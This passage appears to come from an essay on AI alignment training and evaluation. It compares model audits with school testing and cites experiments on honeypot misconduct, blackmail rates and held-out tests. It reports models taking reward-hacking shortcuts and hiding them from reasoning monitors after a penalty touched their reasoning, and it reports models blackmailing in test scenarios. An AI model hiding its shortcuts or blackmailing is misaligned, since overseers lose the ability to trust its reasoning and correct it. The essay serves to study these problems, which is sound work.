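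A filter might also discard useful prompts. If all scenarios were equally hard, a misconduct rate of 22 percent would give both passes and failures in 86 percent of groups of eight. At a misconduct rate of 3 percent, only 22 percent of groups would be mixed. The filter would therefore keep most test-like scenarios at the start and drop most of them later. Its effect on the advice prompts is harder to predict, because Kutasov and colleagues don't report how often Sonnet 4's first answers were acceptable. If nearly all of them were, a filter with a lenient grader would have thrown out the most efficient data in the study.

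An experiment in the appendix is more relevant to difficulty. During training, the researchers also placed a system prompt before well-behaved answers, instructing the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. That instruction makes misconduct more likely, so the scenario is harder in the testers' sense. They report that it reduced misconduct by more. This suggests that pressure to misbehave can be useful in training, but they weren't aiming for any particular pass rate, so the result is only weak evidence on whether one half is the right target.

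### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Anything that developers use to check a model can become a target of training, including the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This reasoning can serve as a kind of audit as long as nothing in training depends on its content.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this separation failed because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any released model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

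During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with them, fell by 61 percent, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

Together, these figures show that the 61 percent drop in telltale words was misleading. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the typical features, the model took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. Mentioned shortcuts fell by only a tenth, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Most of the drop in telltale words would then have to come from briefer or vaguer mentions, not from fewer shortcuts.

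In a comparison run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, Google found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. In school-testing terms, the penalty attached stakes to the audit, which then showed a false gain.

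### Broad training and the tests it uses up

One way to avoid narrow gains is to train on a wider range of situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* draws an analogy to computer vision, where a network trained on forks with three to five tines may recognize a new fork of similar design but fail on a wooden one with two. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful in chats may have learned nothing reliable about whether to copy itself to another computer when a user argues persuasively for it. The essay recommends adding such decisions to training and varying their setting, length and details so that the model learns which features matter.

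Anthropic's most direct evidence for breadth comes from a reinforcement learning experiment in which Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat prompts with harmful requests. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for it. Adding these versions to the training mix made behaviour in the honeypots improve slightly but significantly faster. Variety may not have been the only cause. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which helping would be acceptable, which probably made the requests harder to refuse, so difficulty may have changed too.

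They had larger effects when they trained on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems instead of conversations. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't written around blackmail or the other honeypots. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier comparison because this model had received little other safety training. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

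*Broadening the training set for alignment* reports little research that tests its idea directly on alignment, and it warns that broadening the training set may give false confidence. If most of a model's training rewards one goal, the model's later reasoning may undo the effect of a few examples in which it professes another. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in environments that encourage it.

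Broad training also leaves less material for audits, because a developer who trains on every kind of serious decision anyone can think of has no unfamiliar kind left to test. The developer can avoid this by holding back whole categories instead of individual prompts. For example, it could train the model on decisions about influence and secrecy, and use decisions about being shut down only in the audit. But the model then gets no direct training on an important category, at least until the developer replaces the audit.

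An audit can lose its value even if none of its items enters training. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and looked for solutions that did well on a held-out test. This is sensible, but the test therefore influenced which data they kept. Linn makes the same point about schools, where tests useful for monitoring become less dependable once they carry high stakes.

Part of this effect is luck. Suppose a developer compares 20 training sets that all leave a true misconduct rate of 5 percent, and tests each resulting model on 200 scenarios. The best of the 20 will typically show a rate of about 2.5 percent, but its rate would return to about 5 percent on a fresh set of scenarios. Luck of this size can't explain a fall from 22 to 1 percent. But repeated selection can also favour data that suits the peculiarities of three particular honeypots, and more runs on the same honeypots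 won't reveal that. The broader assessment is therefore important to Anthropic's case, provided it influenced the choice of data less.

Publishing an audit scenario also makes it a weaker test. Sonnet 4's training data couldn't have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario, but the data for models pretrained after Anthropic described it might have. A rate of zero in a later model, such as the one Anthropic reports for Opus 4.5, is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same rate would have been in Sonnet 4.

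On balance, the objection is a reason to limit and renew held-out tests, not to train more narrowly. The experiments with test-like scenarios show the risk of narrow training, which only a held-out measure exposed. Linn advised states to use several indicators and write new tests every year. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) also recommends several measures, along with attainable targets and a larger role for professional judgment. A developer could follow this advice by using one set of tests to guide daily decisions and running another only before a release.

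Model developers can replace a test more easily than schools can. When a state replaces all its questions, it loses the anchor items that let it compare this year's pupils with last year's. Giving last year's pupils the new test wouldn't restore the comparison, because they are now a year older. A developer who has saved last year's model can compare it with this year's by giving both the new test under identical conditions.
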